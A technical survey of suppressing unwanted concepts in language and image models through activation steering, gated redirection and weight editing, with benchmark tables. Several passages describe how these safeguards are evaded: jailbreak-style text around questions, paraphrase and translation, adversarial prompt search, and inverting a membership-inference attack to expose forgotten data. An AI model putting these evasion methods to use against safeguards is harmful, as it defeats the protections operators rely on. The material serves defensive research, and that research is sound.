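Researchers often find a concept's direction by taking a difference of means. They run the model on texts about the concept and on other texts, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the other texts' average from the concept texts' average. For example, if the average is (3, 4) for texts about the unwanted subject and (3, 2) for other texts, the difference is (0, 2), so the second number represents the subject. A probe, the kind of small classifier that Ramnauth and Scassellati used to look for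 white bears, also provides a direction. Its score rises fastest along its weight vector w, so w scaled to length 1 can serve as the concept's direction.

Suppose a prompt produces the activation h = (3, 4), where the second coordinate measures how much of the subject is present. Subtracting (0, 2) gives (3, 2). Subtracting a fixed amount can overshoot, as a fixed weight does in negative guidance. For example, (3, 0.5) would become (3, −1.5), which points away from the subject. Projection, which SAFREE applies to an image model's text vectors, removes exactly as much of the subject as is present, so (3, 4) and (3, 0.5) both become (3, 0).

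Rotation changes an activation's direction but keeps its length. The original (3, 4) has length 5, and subtracting (0, 2) gives (3, 2), which has length 3.61. Multiplying (3, 2) by 5/3.61 restores the length and gives (4.16, 2.77), about 19 degrees from the original. The length is restored because changing it can disturb the later layers and make the text incoherent. However, rescaling also enlarges the part of the activation unrelated to the subject, here from 3 to 4.16.

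### Training the displacement into the weights

RMU, the weight-changing method that did best on hazardous knowledge in Thaker and colleagues' comparison, is short for representation misdirection for unlearning. It picks a random direction u and trains the weights to move activations towards it whenever the text comes from the forget set. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, give the loss in a form equivalent to

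‖h_f′ − cu‖² + α‖h_r′ − h_r‖²

Here h_f′ is the altered model's activation on a forget-set text, and c sets the length of the target. The second term, weighted by α, penalises any difference between the altered and original activations, h_r′ and h_r, on retain-set texts. RMU thus moves the activations for all forget-set texts towards a single point and is meant to leave other activations unchanged.

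Dang and colleagues studied a variant that is closer to steering. It trains the model toward h_f + cu, the original activation plus a fixed displacement. If cu were (0, −2), the model would be trained to produce (3, 2) in place of (3, 4), the same change that subtraction makes while the model runs. ESD likewise trains an image model to reproduce the effect of negative guidance. Dang and colleagues also trained models to project a direction out. For u, they used either a random direction or the weight vector of a probe for a general concept, such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal.

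The table shows their results for Zephyr-7B, with hazardous biology and cybersecurity texts as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. WMDP is the average over the biology and cybersecurity questions. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | WMDP ↓ | MMLU ↑ | TruthfulQA ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 39.0 |
| Trained towards a random direction | 25.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
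| Trained towards truthfulness | 28.2 | 54.9 | 44.9 |
| Trained to project out a random direction | 50.2 | 57.7 | 38.6 |
| Trained to project out truthfulness | 32.9 | 52.0 | 26.1 |

Training towards almost any direction brought accuracy on WMDP close to the 25% expected from guessing. A positive sentiment direction gave 26.5% and a refusal direction gave 26.7%. The direction evidently doesn't have to represent biology or hacking, as long as training displaces the activations so far that the later layers can no longer use them. The direction must stay the same throughout training, though. When the researchers drew a new random direction at every step, the updates cancelled out and accuracy fell only to 53.1%.

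Projecting out a random direction barely worked because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is very likely to be almost perpendicular to the concept direction, so projecting it out removes very little of the concept. For activations with 4,096 numbers, Dang and colleagues' bound gives a probability of at least 98.8% that the cosine between a random direction and a given concept direction is within 0.05 of zero.

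The chosen concept also changed the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs. Llama-3-8B originally refused 3.8% of a set of harmless instructions. After training shifted its activations on the forget set towards the refusal direction, it refused all of them, although its score on MMLU, the usual check on general knowledge, fell only from 63.8 to 62.5. The retain set of encyclopedia text apparently did nothing to protect ordinary requests. Dang and colleagues present such side effects as both a risk and a possible tool.

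Dang and colleagues then steered the original Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B with concept directions at inference time, without changing the weights. Increasing the steering strength changed the TruthfulQA scores as intended. But the WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together, so steering never suppressed hazardous knowledge selectively. They conclude that this kind of steering can produce the behaviour associated with a concept but can't make a model unlearn. They also acknowledge that training may only mask the knowledge rather than erase it.

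### GUARD-IT

In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) use a method called GUARD-IT and reach the opposite conclusion about steering. They identify three weaknesses in the standard method: a single direction for a varied forget set averages conflicting directions, steering every input damages unrelated answers, and plain subtraction changes the length of the activations. GUARD-IT addresses these with clustering, a gate and rotation, respectively.

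To prepare, GUARD-IT sorts the forget set into clusters using a sentence encoder, a small separate model that gives texts on the same topic similar vectors. It chooses the number of clusters that separates them best. It then runs the language model on the documents and averages the activations at one layer to get one vector for each cluster and a reference vector r for the whole retain set. This takes between 1.3 and 10.6 minutes on one GPU for the Llama models tested.

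When a user asks something, the encoder converts the question into a vector and the gate compares it with the centre of each cluster. If no cosine similarity reaches 0.55, the model runs normally. Otherwise GUARD-IT averages the vectors of all the matching clusters into p and removes the part that p shares with the retain set:

v = p − (p·r/‖r‖²) r

With p = (3, 4) and r = (3, 2), v is about (−0.92, 1.38), which is perpendicular to r. Steering with a plain difference of means suppressed the forget set about as well, but made the smaller models less fluent at high strengths. GUARD-IT scales v to the typical length of an activation, subtracts α times the scaled vector from the activation, and restores the activation's original length. The main tests on Llama used an α of 0.2 or 0.3. If the scaled vector is perpendicular to an activation and has the same length, an α of 0.2 turns the activation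 by about 11 degrees.

The steering works best about a quarter of the way through the model's layers, which is earlier than usual for steering behaviour. Turani and colleagues suggest that models encode facts about particular people earlier than abstract traits, and that steering early leaves more layers to turn the altered activations into coherent text.

#### Results on TOFU

The researchers compared GUARD-IT with 12 methods that edit weights and 4 that act at inference time. The inference-time methods include CAST, an earlier form of conditional steering, and ECO, which corrupts the encoded prompt when a classifier flags it. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. The table shows results for forgetting 5% of TOFU's invented authors, on the smallest and largest Llama models tested. The forgetting score rises as the model stops reproducing the answers it was meant to forget and assigns them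 less probability. Text quality is a classifier's average confidence that the answers aren't gibberish, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility.

| Method | 1B forgetting | 1B utility | 1B text quality | 1B overall | 8B forgetting | 8B utility | 8B text quality | 8B overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
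| Retrained model | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| *Weights changed* | | | | | | | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| RMU | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
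| *Weights unchanged* | | | | | | | | |
| ECO | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| CAST | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GUARD-IT | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.58 |

GUARD-IT clearly beat the other inference-time methods. It also almost matched the retrained model at 1B, but its advantage shrank as models grew. At 3B, UNDIAL scored 0.64 overall and GUARD-IT 0.61. At 8B, both UNDIAL and SimNPO did better than GUARD-IT. SimNPO's text was much worse than GUARD-IT's, but UNDIAL was ahead on forgetting, utility and text quality.

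When the task was to forget only 1% of the authors, GUARD-IT had the best overall score at 1B and 3B and came second at 8B. Tuning it for the 8B model raised its score from 0.58 to 0.64. Suppression can still fail completely for a single fact. In one answer, the steered 8B model gave the correct occupations for an invented author's parents, florist and game developer, whereas the 3B model gave florist for the mother and chef for the father.

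Turani and colleagues describe GUARD-IT as the only method to suppress memorised answers in every Llama test without damaging the model. This claim depends partly on UNDIAL's low forgetting score of 0.08 on the 3B model with 1% of the authors to forget. But in the paper's test of compressed models, UNDIAL scored 0.71 on the same task after 8-bit rounding. Such mild compression is unlikely to cause so much forgetting by itself, so the two tests probably used differently trained copies. RMU may also have been at a disadvantage, since it had a forgetting score of 0.60 on TOFU in Merchant and Levy's comparison.

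Results were mixed on other model families. GUARD-IT did best on both sizes of Gemma 4 and came close to the retrained models. On the 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, with 5% of the authors to forget, it scored 0.38 on forgetting, compared with 0.48 for UNDIAL and 0.55 for the retrained model.

The result of the statistical comparison with a retrained model also depends on how many authors the model must forget. With 1% of the authors to forget, forget quality was 0.77 at 1B and 0.92 at 3B, far above the threshold of 0.05. With 5%, it was between 0.001 and 0.01 at all three model sizes, so the test distinguished GUARD-IT from retraining. Part of the difference arises because the number of questions rises from 40 to 200, which makes the test more sensitive.

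#### Refusing instead of rotating

To separate the effect of the gate from that of the rotation, Turani and colleagues kept the gate and replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse, much like the filter and prompt that Thaker and colleagues tested. On the 1B model, with 1% of the authors to forget, the forgetting score was 0.13 with the instruction and 0.68 with GUARD-IT. Turani and colleagues explain that the score depends largely on the probability the model assigns to the true answer. They think an instruction leaves that probability mostly unchanged, while the rotation changes the computation that produces it, and they consider this the difference between a guardrail and effective unlearning.

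But the model evidently didn't follow the instruction. Its replies still contained 80% of the forgotten answers, as measured by ROUGE-L, which counts words that appear in the same order. A refusal would contain almost none. GUARD-IT's replies contained 50%, though some overlap is unavoidable because answers repeat the wording of the questions. The comparison therefore shows that rotation works on a small model that ignores instructions, but it is weaker evidence about a model that follows them.

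#### Mistakes by the gate

A question that doesn't trigger the gate goes to the original model. In the 1B model, with 5% of the authors to forget, the gate fired on 86% of plain questions about those authors. When the researchers surrounded the questions with text designed to get past safeguards, it fired on 74%. It also fired on 1% of unrelated questions. For the questions with this added text, the model's responses overlapped less with the forgotten answers when the gate was on (0.37) than when it was off (0.63).

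Paraphrasing the questions made no visible difference in a test with 1% of the authors. But plain keyword matching worked as well as the sentence encoder, so the gate may mostly detect topic words. TOFU is an easy test for such a gate, as it was for Thaker and colleagues' keyword search.

When the gate does fire, GUARD-IT can suppress too much. On MUSE News, it reduced the model's score on questions about the forgotten articles to 0.7, whereas a retrained model scored 33.1. Too much suppression can also reveal what the operator wanted to hide. In a test of whether an attacker can identify training examples, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect identification. Attacks on the original model scored about 1. With GUARD-IT, most scored about 0.25, because the forgotten texts now looked less familiar than texts the model was never trained on. An attacker who knows this can reverse the attack's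 guesses and score about 0.75.

#### Hazardous knowledge and repeated requests

GUARD-IT can be compared directly with RMU on WMDP-Cyber. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on that benchmark from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. RMU's published figures are 28.2% on WMDP-Cyber and 57.5% on MMLU. WMDP-Cyber has 1,987 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the 1.7-point difference could easily be chance. Turani and colleagues also chose GUARD-IT's layer and strength for this model by evaluating a range of settings, so it is safer to call the result a tie. Even a tie shows that steering can suppress hazardous answers as selectively as RMU does.

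The average MMLU score is a limited check on selectivity because it covers 57 subjects. A model could lose everything it knows about one of them, such as computer security, and its average would fall by less than a point.

Steering has a clearer advantage when requests to forget arrive one after another. Turani and colleagues divided the authors into ten groups and had each method forget one group at a time. GUARD-IT regrouped the accumulated documents each time, and its overall score stayed at 0.62 for the 1B model. By the tenth round, scores had fallen to zero for half of the 16 combinations of weight-editing method and model size. With steering, an operator can also inspect or withdraw one request without affecting the weights. But the operator has to protect both the original model and the stored vectors, which come from the data someone wanted forgotten.

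### Nullify

A gate that is either on or off treats a question just below the threshold as if it had nothing to do with the subject. Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nullify*, replaced it with a matrix that makes the correction large for forget-set questions and small for others. Their method adds the same correction to every token of the prompt, in each of ten layers:

h_t + αMh*

Here h_t is the activation at token t, h* is the activation at the last token of the user's prompt, and α is negative. The correction changes the model's activations on the prompt, and the model then generates its reply from them without further steering.

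To find the forget direction r, the researchers run the model on each forget-set question twice, once followed by the memorised answer and once by a statement such as "I don't know". They subtract the second average from the first, so r points from abstaining towards answering. The matrix M then has two jobs, which the method assigns to separate factors:

M = DP

The factor P removes the directions that the activations of retained prompts use most. D maps what remains of the forget-set activations onto r. Both come from formulas and need no training.

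In the two-number example, suppose all retained prompts have activations along the first axis, such as (5, 0). P then sets the first number to zero. The forget-set activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and D turns this into r, which is again (0, 2). With α = −1, the steered activation is (3, 2). The retained activation (5, 0) gets no correction, and one slightly off the axis, such as (5, 0.2), gets a twentieth of the correction that (3, 4) gets.

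Zhai and colleagues say that this protects retained prompts by construction, but the protection would be exact only if those prompts left some directions completely unused. P keeps the three-quarters of directions that they use least, even if their activations there aren't zero. The construction also guarantees nothing about prompts outside the sample. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, the probability of the correct answers about the other authors fell from 0.99 to 0.86. The wording of the replies hardly changed, so the loss was small in practice.

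On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 5% of the authors to be forgotten, Nullify had a forget quality of 0.96 and an overall utility of 0.62, which matched the retrained model's. SimNPO had a forget quality of 0.99 and a utility of 0.58. With 10% of the authors to be forgotten, forget quality was 0.58 for Nullify and 0.45 for SimNPO, and their utility was equal. Each Nullify run took 5.2 minutes, including evaluation, compared with 27.4 for SimNPO, and used less than a fifth of the memory.

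These rankings may not carry over to other models. SimNPO's forget quality when forgetting 5% of the authors was 0.99 here but below 0.00001 on the two smaller Llama models that Turani and colleagues used. Neither team tested the other's method. Zhai and colleagues ran Nullify at the strength where its forget quality peaked. As with Divergence Decoding, that strength is hard to find without a retrained model.

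High forget quality didn't prevent direct leaks. Zhai and colleagues checked how often a reply contained an exact piece of the forgotten answer:

| Type of question | Original model | Retrained model | Nullify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.5% | 8.5% | 25.3% |
| Paraphrased | 47.8% | 12.8% | 21.8% |
| Fill in the blank | 35.8% | 15.3% | 6.0% |

The model steered with Nullify still gave part of the answer to a quarter of the plain questions, three times as often as the retrained model. On adversarial prompts, it leaked more than the retrained model in four of the six families and far less in the other two. Both models averaged 9.5% across the six families, but only by a coincidence of which families were included.

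On MUSE News, Nullify came closer than GUARD-IT to matching the retrained model. Nullify scored 0.27 on questions about the forgotten articles, compared with 0.33 for the retrained model and 0.63 for the original. The score for knowledge of the retained articles fell only from 0.54 to 0.51.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from the many it has learned. Some features correspond to recognisable subjects. Turani and colleagues cite 2024 work by Farrell, Lau and Conmy as an example of unlearning by multiplying such features by a negative number. If a feature for the unwanted subject contributes (0, 2) to the activation (3, 4), setting it to zero gives (3, 2), and reversing its sign gives (3, 0).

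An inactive feature has an activation of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by a negative number. If the feature is active only when the text concerns the subject, the intervention therefore doesn't change how the model processes other text. Later researchers developed this idea in several directions; for example, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues proposed dynamic guardrails based on sparse autoencoders in 2025 and argued that these can make unlearning more precise.

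### Why steering failed in one study

Dang and colleagues may have got a negative result because they describe no gate to select which inputs to displace. A displacement applied to every input affects a question about pathogens and a question about history in the same way, so WMDP and MMLU scores should fall together or not at all, as they did. In the trained models, the weights learned from the retain term when not to apply the displacement.

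The other two teams' results support this explanation. When Turani and colleagues removed both the gate and the clusters from GUARD-IT, the 1B model's utility fell from 0.60 to zero. The 3B model's utility fell less, from 0.67 to 0.52, but its forgetting score also fell, from 0.66 to 0.49. Zhai and colleagues removed P from Nullify and found no strength that worked. Utility was only 0.36 at −0.3, the best strength for this version, and 0.01 at −1.0.

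The choice of direction could also explain the failure. Dang and colleagues steered with directions for concepts such as truthfulness, and there is little reason to expect a more truthful model to know less about viruses. Yet training towards truthfulness cut the WMDP score to 28.2, and training towards a random direction cut it further, so this kind of training can suppress a subject that the direction doesn't represent. Steering may depend more on the choice of direction than training does. Replacing Nullify's forget direction with a random one of the same length lowered forget quality from 0.97 to 0.47, which is still well above the threshold of 0.05, and left utility at 0.60.

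The missing gate therefore explains the failure better than the choice of direction does, though the direction seems to affect how well selective steering works. The evidence is indirect because the ablations used TOFU and the failure involved hazardous knowledge. Testing the truthfulness direction with GUARD-IT's gate on WMDP would separate the two explanations more clearly.

If selectivity decides the outcome, the choice between steering and training depends on which does less harm when it acts on the wrong requests or misses the right ones. A displacement stored in the weights needs no separate gate, but it can affect ordinary requests, as when Llama-3-8B began refusing harmless instructions. GUARD-IT left 99% of unrelated questions alone, but when its gate missed a question, the original model answered with nothing suppressed.

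## Whether suppression survives a change of wording

GUARD-IT's gate works only if something in a question identifies it as being about a forgotten author. Methods that change the weights can also depend on wording, though less visibly. ESD trains an image model on a concept's name, and UCE changes what the name refers to, so a user who describes the concept in other words may still get it. Users can word their requests however they like, but developers mostly test their safeguards with prompts similar to the ones they trained on.

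### Kinds of rewording

Suppose a developer has suppressed "cat" using prompts such as "a photo of a cat". The table lists nine ways a user could vary the request.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| New template | There is a cat by the doorway |
| Synonym | A photo of a kitty |
| Paraphrase | A snapshot of somebody's feline companion |
| Translation | Une photo d'un chat |
| Indirect description | A small whiskered pet that purrs and chases mice |
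| Narrower term | A photo of a Siamese |
| Broader term | A photo of a household pet |
| Composition with attributes or other objects | A large blue cat and a potted plant |
| Adversarially searched text | (none given) |

New templates and compositions usually keep the word "cat", so a safeguard that works from the name has a fair chance of catching them. The other kinds of rewording usually drop the word. With broader terms, the proper scope of the safeguard is also unclear. A request for a household pet doesn't specify a cat, but a cat would satisfy it, and it isn't obvious how strongly the safeguard should suppress cats in that case.

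In an adversarial search, a program revises a prompt until the suppressed concept returns. Results on prompts found this way are better evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve than of what ordinary users will see.

### The argument from wording

There is a simple argument that suppression based on a name must leak:

1. A suppression method changes the output only when it meets a certain cue.
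2. The cue comes from the wording of the prompt.
3. The model can produce the concept from prompts that lack this wording.

It follows that some prompts will produce the concept without triggering the suppression.

The argument is valid, but how much it proves depends on what counts as "this wording". For a list of banned words, the third premise is true, as shown by the prompts that produced Mario without naming him. But most methods work on vectors from a text encoder, and the vector for "kitty" is close to the one for "cat", so the cue covers more than the name. If it covered every prompt that leads to a cat, the third premise would be false. The argument therefore proves a leak for word lists but only gives a reason to expect one for methods that use learned representations. It also doesn't show how large the leak will be.

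In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure how broad the cue is. Their method, Text Encoder Alignment, fine-tunes only the text encoder, which takes five seconds and uses 250 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains the concept, and the other, the anchor, describes a similar scene without it. A second network is trained to distinguish the two kinds of prompt by the encoder's output, while the encoder is trained to make them indistinguishable. Another loss term keeps the output for anchor prompts close to what it was before fine-tuning.

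Let R_c be the share of concept prompts that still produce the concept, and R_a the same share for anchor prompts. Then

R_c ≤ R_a + d/2

where d measures how well the best classifier of a suitable kind can separate the two sets of encoded prompts. It is twice the largest difference between the shares of each set that such a classifier accepts. If the best one accepts 10% of the concept prompts and 5% of the anchors, d is 0.1. With R_a at 1%, at most 6% of concept prompts can then produce the concept.

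The bound relies on the rest of the image model receiving only the encoded prompt. If "a cat on a chair" and "a dog on a chair" have the same encoding, the model can't treat them differently. But the bound holds only for the population of prompts on which d was small. Prompts that describe the concept without naming it, or prompts in another language, form a different population with its own d. Farashah and colleagues also measured separability with a simple linear classifier, which may miss differences that the image model can use.

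Acting on a concept's name alone isn't enough, because a transformer mixes information between tokens and other words in the prompt pick up part of the concept. In CLIP's text encoder, each token takes in information from the tokens before it. The vector for "forest" therefore carries some information about the cat in "a cat in a forest", but none in "a forest with a cat". A new sentence structure changes where the cue is, even if the words stay the same. In an ablation, Farashah and colleagues tested attacks on a model trained to suppress nudity. When they aligned only the words that express the concept, the attacks succeeded 11.8% of the time. Aligning every word lowered this to 1.1%.

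### Adjectives, categories and neighbours

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SEE from 79 everyday objects. Each prompt names an object with at most one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, as in "a small red wooden car". This gives 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. For each of six erasure methods, they generated four images per prompt, or 20,224 per model.

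Erasing "car" should also erase "red car" but not "bus". The next table gives results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with CLIP as the judge. Three other judges gave similar figures. SPM trains a small adapter, and AdvUnlearn fine-tunes the text encoder on adversarial prompts. The last column comes from a separate test of attribute leakage, described below.

| Method | Erased object still appears ↓ | Other objects appear ↑ | Attribute appears on the wrong object ↓ |
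|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

When Lu and colleagues used ordinary prompts, the erased object appeared in only about 4% of images with UCE, RECE and ESD-x. Here it appeared in 23% to 33% of images with UCE, RECE and ESD, even though the prompts still contain its name. The two studies used different objects, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The erased object appeared more often as more attributes were added to the prompt. In one example, every method suppressed the bird when the prompt was "a bird" but drew one when it was "a red bird".

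UCE's edit has less effect on text vectors that are less similar to the erased concept's vector, which may explain why adjectives matter. If the vector for "car" in a long description has a similarity of 0.6 to the vector for "car" alone, it gets about 60% of the redirection, which may not be enough to change what the model draws.

A broader edit would catch more of these variants, but the methods already do too much damage to other concepts. Even with UCE, which preserved other objects best, only two-thirds of images showed them correctly. The damage was greatest for concepts close to the target, and after erasing "blue couch" no method could produce a blue chair. Because the edits miss some descriptions of the target while also damaging related concepts, changing their strength is unlikely to be an easy fix.

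Another side effect is attribute leakage. Saha and colleagues prompted for two objects and gave an attribute only to the erased one, as in "a wooden bench and a bird". After "bench" was erased, the bird often came out wooden. The unmodified model makes this kind of mistake in 35% of images, and erasure raised the rate by 17 to 26 percentage points. Attention maps suggest that "wooden" still influences the image after erasure and that its effect shifts to the remaining object. A test that checks only for benches would count such an image as a successful erasure.

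#### From a category to its members

In another test, the researchers erased a whole category by name and then prompted the model for members of it. After they erased "vehicle", between 91.6% and 95.4% of the images for prompts such as "a car" still showed a vehicle, compared with 95.7% for the unmodified model. For seven of the eleven categories, the rate stayed above 80% with every method. The paper gives the number as eight in its text, but in its table three methods are slightly below 80% for electronics.

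Some of these categories, such as "outdoor" and "indoor", are dataset labels more than concepts anyone would want to erase, and there is little reason to expect a model to connect the word "outdoor" with a bench. "Vehicle", "animal" and "food" are fairer tests, and the methods did just as badly on them. This failure matters for subjects such as violence, where a developer is likely to name the category but users are likely to ask for specific instances of it.

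Listing the variants of a concept's name doesn't fully solve the problem. Saha and colleagues erased all 63 variants of the name at once for a couch and a teddy bear, and the models still drew both. Erasing the variants one after another worked better. None of the models then drew a teddy bear, though two still produced something like a couch.

SEE covers no steering methods, and its prompts describe objects by name and attribute. *EMMA* (2025) tested five erasure methods in five domains and found that erased concepts often reappeared when prompts described them without naming them. It also found that erasure can amplify gender and ethnic biases.

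### Replacing cats with dogs

Rewording a prompt doesn't always defeat an edit. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, trained models to draw a dog whenever a prompt asks for a cat. During training, each model generates an image from a prompt such as "a small cat on a chair". At each step, it learns to make the update that a frozen copy of the original model would make for "a small dog on a chair". Most earlier methods instead train on noisy images that the edited model may never produce when it runs.

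The training prompts followed a few short templates. The researchers then tested other prompts from those templates and prompts with a new structure, such as "I spotted a cat near a window". A vision-language model checked whether each image showed a cat. Like UCE, CA redirects the target towards a substitute, but CA trains on a fixed set of images from the original model. Z-Image is a recent velocity-predicting model that accepts prompts in English and Chinese.

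| Model and method | Cats, familiar templates | Cats, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| *Stable Diffusion 1.4* | | |
| Unmodified model | 96% | 99% |
| SPM | 39% | 38% |
| UCE | 54% | 38% |
| CA | 8% | 1% |
| OPSD-Erase | 0% | 1% |
| *Z-Image* | | |
| Unmodified model | 100% | 100% |
| ESD-style fine-tuning | 14% | 52% |
| DVE | 20% | 16% |
| OPSD-Erase | 0% | 0.5% |

On Stable Diffusion, no method did noticeably worse with the new wording, and UCE and CA did better. The test is mild because the English examples all contain the word "cat". The results also give little support to the idea that protection against rewording comes from training on the model's own runs, since CA did equally well without such training.

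On Z-Image, suppression by ESD-style fine-tuning, which edits the weights, did not survive the change of wording. It let through more than three times as many cats with the new prompts. DVE, which Zheng and colleagues list among the defences outside the weights, let through slightly fewer, though the difference could be due to chance.

All the training prompts were in English, but half of the new Z-Image prompts were in Chinese. The paper doesn't report results by language. If the ESD-style model drew cats for 14% of the new English prompts, as it did for the familiar ones, it must have drawn them for 90% of the Chinese prompts to reach the average of 52%. The change of language could therefore account for nearly all of the leak. OPSD-Erase produced a cat only about once in 200 prompts, so an edit trained only on English prompts can also work in Chinese.

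Zheng and colleagues chose cats partly because common objects should be harder to suppress than rarer, unsafe subjects. They acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee against sufficiently suggestive prompts.

### Steering and erasure on the same prompts

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) introduced EraseBench, which tests how erasure affects paraphrases, visually similar concepts and members of a broader class, among other relations. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* tested both steering and weight-changing methods on EraseBench's paraphrases and on SEE-style prompts about neighbouring concepts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that still produced nudity.

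| Method | Direct request | Neighbouring concepts | Paraphrases | FID ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 65.2 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 14.2 |
| *Weights changed* | | | | |
| UCE | 23.4 | 58.7 | 60.5 | 14.6 |
| ESD | 4.2 | 41.9 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| RECE | 5.7 | 19.4 | 18.1 | 14.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.2 | 11.8 | 10.7 | 15.8 |
| STEREO | 2.2 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| PARSE | 2.1 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 14.2 |
| *Steering* | | | | |
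| AdaVD | 2.1 | 62.2 | 64.0 | 15.5 |
| Concept Corrector | 2.3 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| TraSCE | 2.2 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 14.5 |
| Semantic Surgery | 2.1 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 14.4 |

Nearly all the methods perform similarly on direct requests. When the request is paraphrased, the concept still appears 6% to 60% of the time with methods that change the weights and 7% to 64% of the time with steering methods. Whether a method changes the weights therefore barely predicts how well it handles paraphrases. AdaVD, which projects the concept's directions out of the attention values, did as well as any method on direct requests but worst of all on paraphrases.

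*To Erase, or Not to Erase* proposes a method called PARSE. It collects words that lead to the target concept, then repeatedly searches for new inputs that bring the concept back and removes their directions too, unless this would damage concepts it should keep. Without the search for new inputs, adversarial prompts from the Ring-A-Bell suite succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the full method. STEREO and AdvUnlearn also train against inputs that recover the concept, and all three methods did better on paraphrases than edits that start from a fixed name.

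The exact figures warrant caution. Some of the same researchers worked on both PARSE and SEE. The paper also reports nearly identical results for Van Gogh and Monet, and for a garbage truck and a parachute. This is hard to explain for such different targets, so the table covers only nudity. The paper's main text describes TraSCE and Semantic Surgery as mostly vulnerable to adversarial attacks, although its tables show attack success below 10% for both. Choi and colleagues also measured TraSCE on Ring-A-Bell and found attack success of 16% to 22%, compared with 3.1% here.

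#### Adversarial suites

Two other teams tested older steering methods and weight edits on the same adversarial suites. The next table gives the average attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion, P4D and Ring-A-Bell prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with nudity again as the target.

| Method | Farashah and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 92.6% | 74.0% |
| *Steering* | | |
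| Safe Latent Diffusion | 82.3% | 54.0% |
| SAFREE | 55.6% | 38.9% |
| *Weights changed* | | |
| SPM | 82.8% | 54.2% |
| ESD | 32.6% | 63.9% |
| UCE | 43.4% | 29.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| The team's own method | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Both teams found Safe Latent Diffusion and SPM about equally weak and AdvUnlearn very strong. They disagree about ESD, which did better than SAFREE in the first column and worse in the second. On Ring-A-Bell alone, Choi and colleagues report an attack success rate against ESD of between 2% and 5%, Farashah and colleagues report 26%, *To Erase, or Not to Erase* reports 36%, and Zheng and colleagues report 51%. The teams may have trained different layers, and they didn't all use the same prompts or detector settings. An attack success rate from one paper is a poor guide to what another team would measure, even when the method and the suite have the same names.

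The ranking also likely depends on the model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Text Encoder Alignment lowered the average rate from 42.8% to 7.5%, compared with 25.1% for SAFREE. Farashah and colleagues then moved the altered encoders into Flux without further training, where the rate fell from 66.2% to 24.5%.

Prompts that real users wrote are a better guide to everyday wording. On I2P, a collection of such prompts that many erasure papers use, Zheng and colleagues found nudity in 34.7% of images from the unmodified model. The rate fell to 17.3% with Safe Latent Diffusion, 10.2% with SAFREE, 31.2% with ESD, 8.2% with UCE and 0.5% with OPSD-Erase. Many of these prompts don't directly ask for nudity, so a safeguard that only recognises direct requests would miss them.

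### Checking the image instead of the prompt

The argument from wording appears not to apply to some steering methods, because its second premise doesn't hold for them. Concept Removal Guidance and Concept Corrector both check the partly denoised image for signs of the target concept. If a cat is forming, it shouldn't matter whether the user wrote "cat", "kitty" or "un chat".

The table of paraphrase results partly supports this. Concept Corrector let through 7.9% of paraphrased requests, compared with 39.7% for ESD and 60.5% for UCE. But Semantic Surgery did slightly better, and it works mainly on the prompt. It estimates how much of the target concept the text vectors contain and subtracts a matching amount. A broad cue can evidently come from either checking the image or analysing the whole prompt well.

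Methods that check the image can still depend on how the operator words things. Concept Removal Guidance, for instance, let more attacks through when the researchers worded its negative prompt differently.

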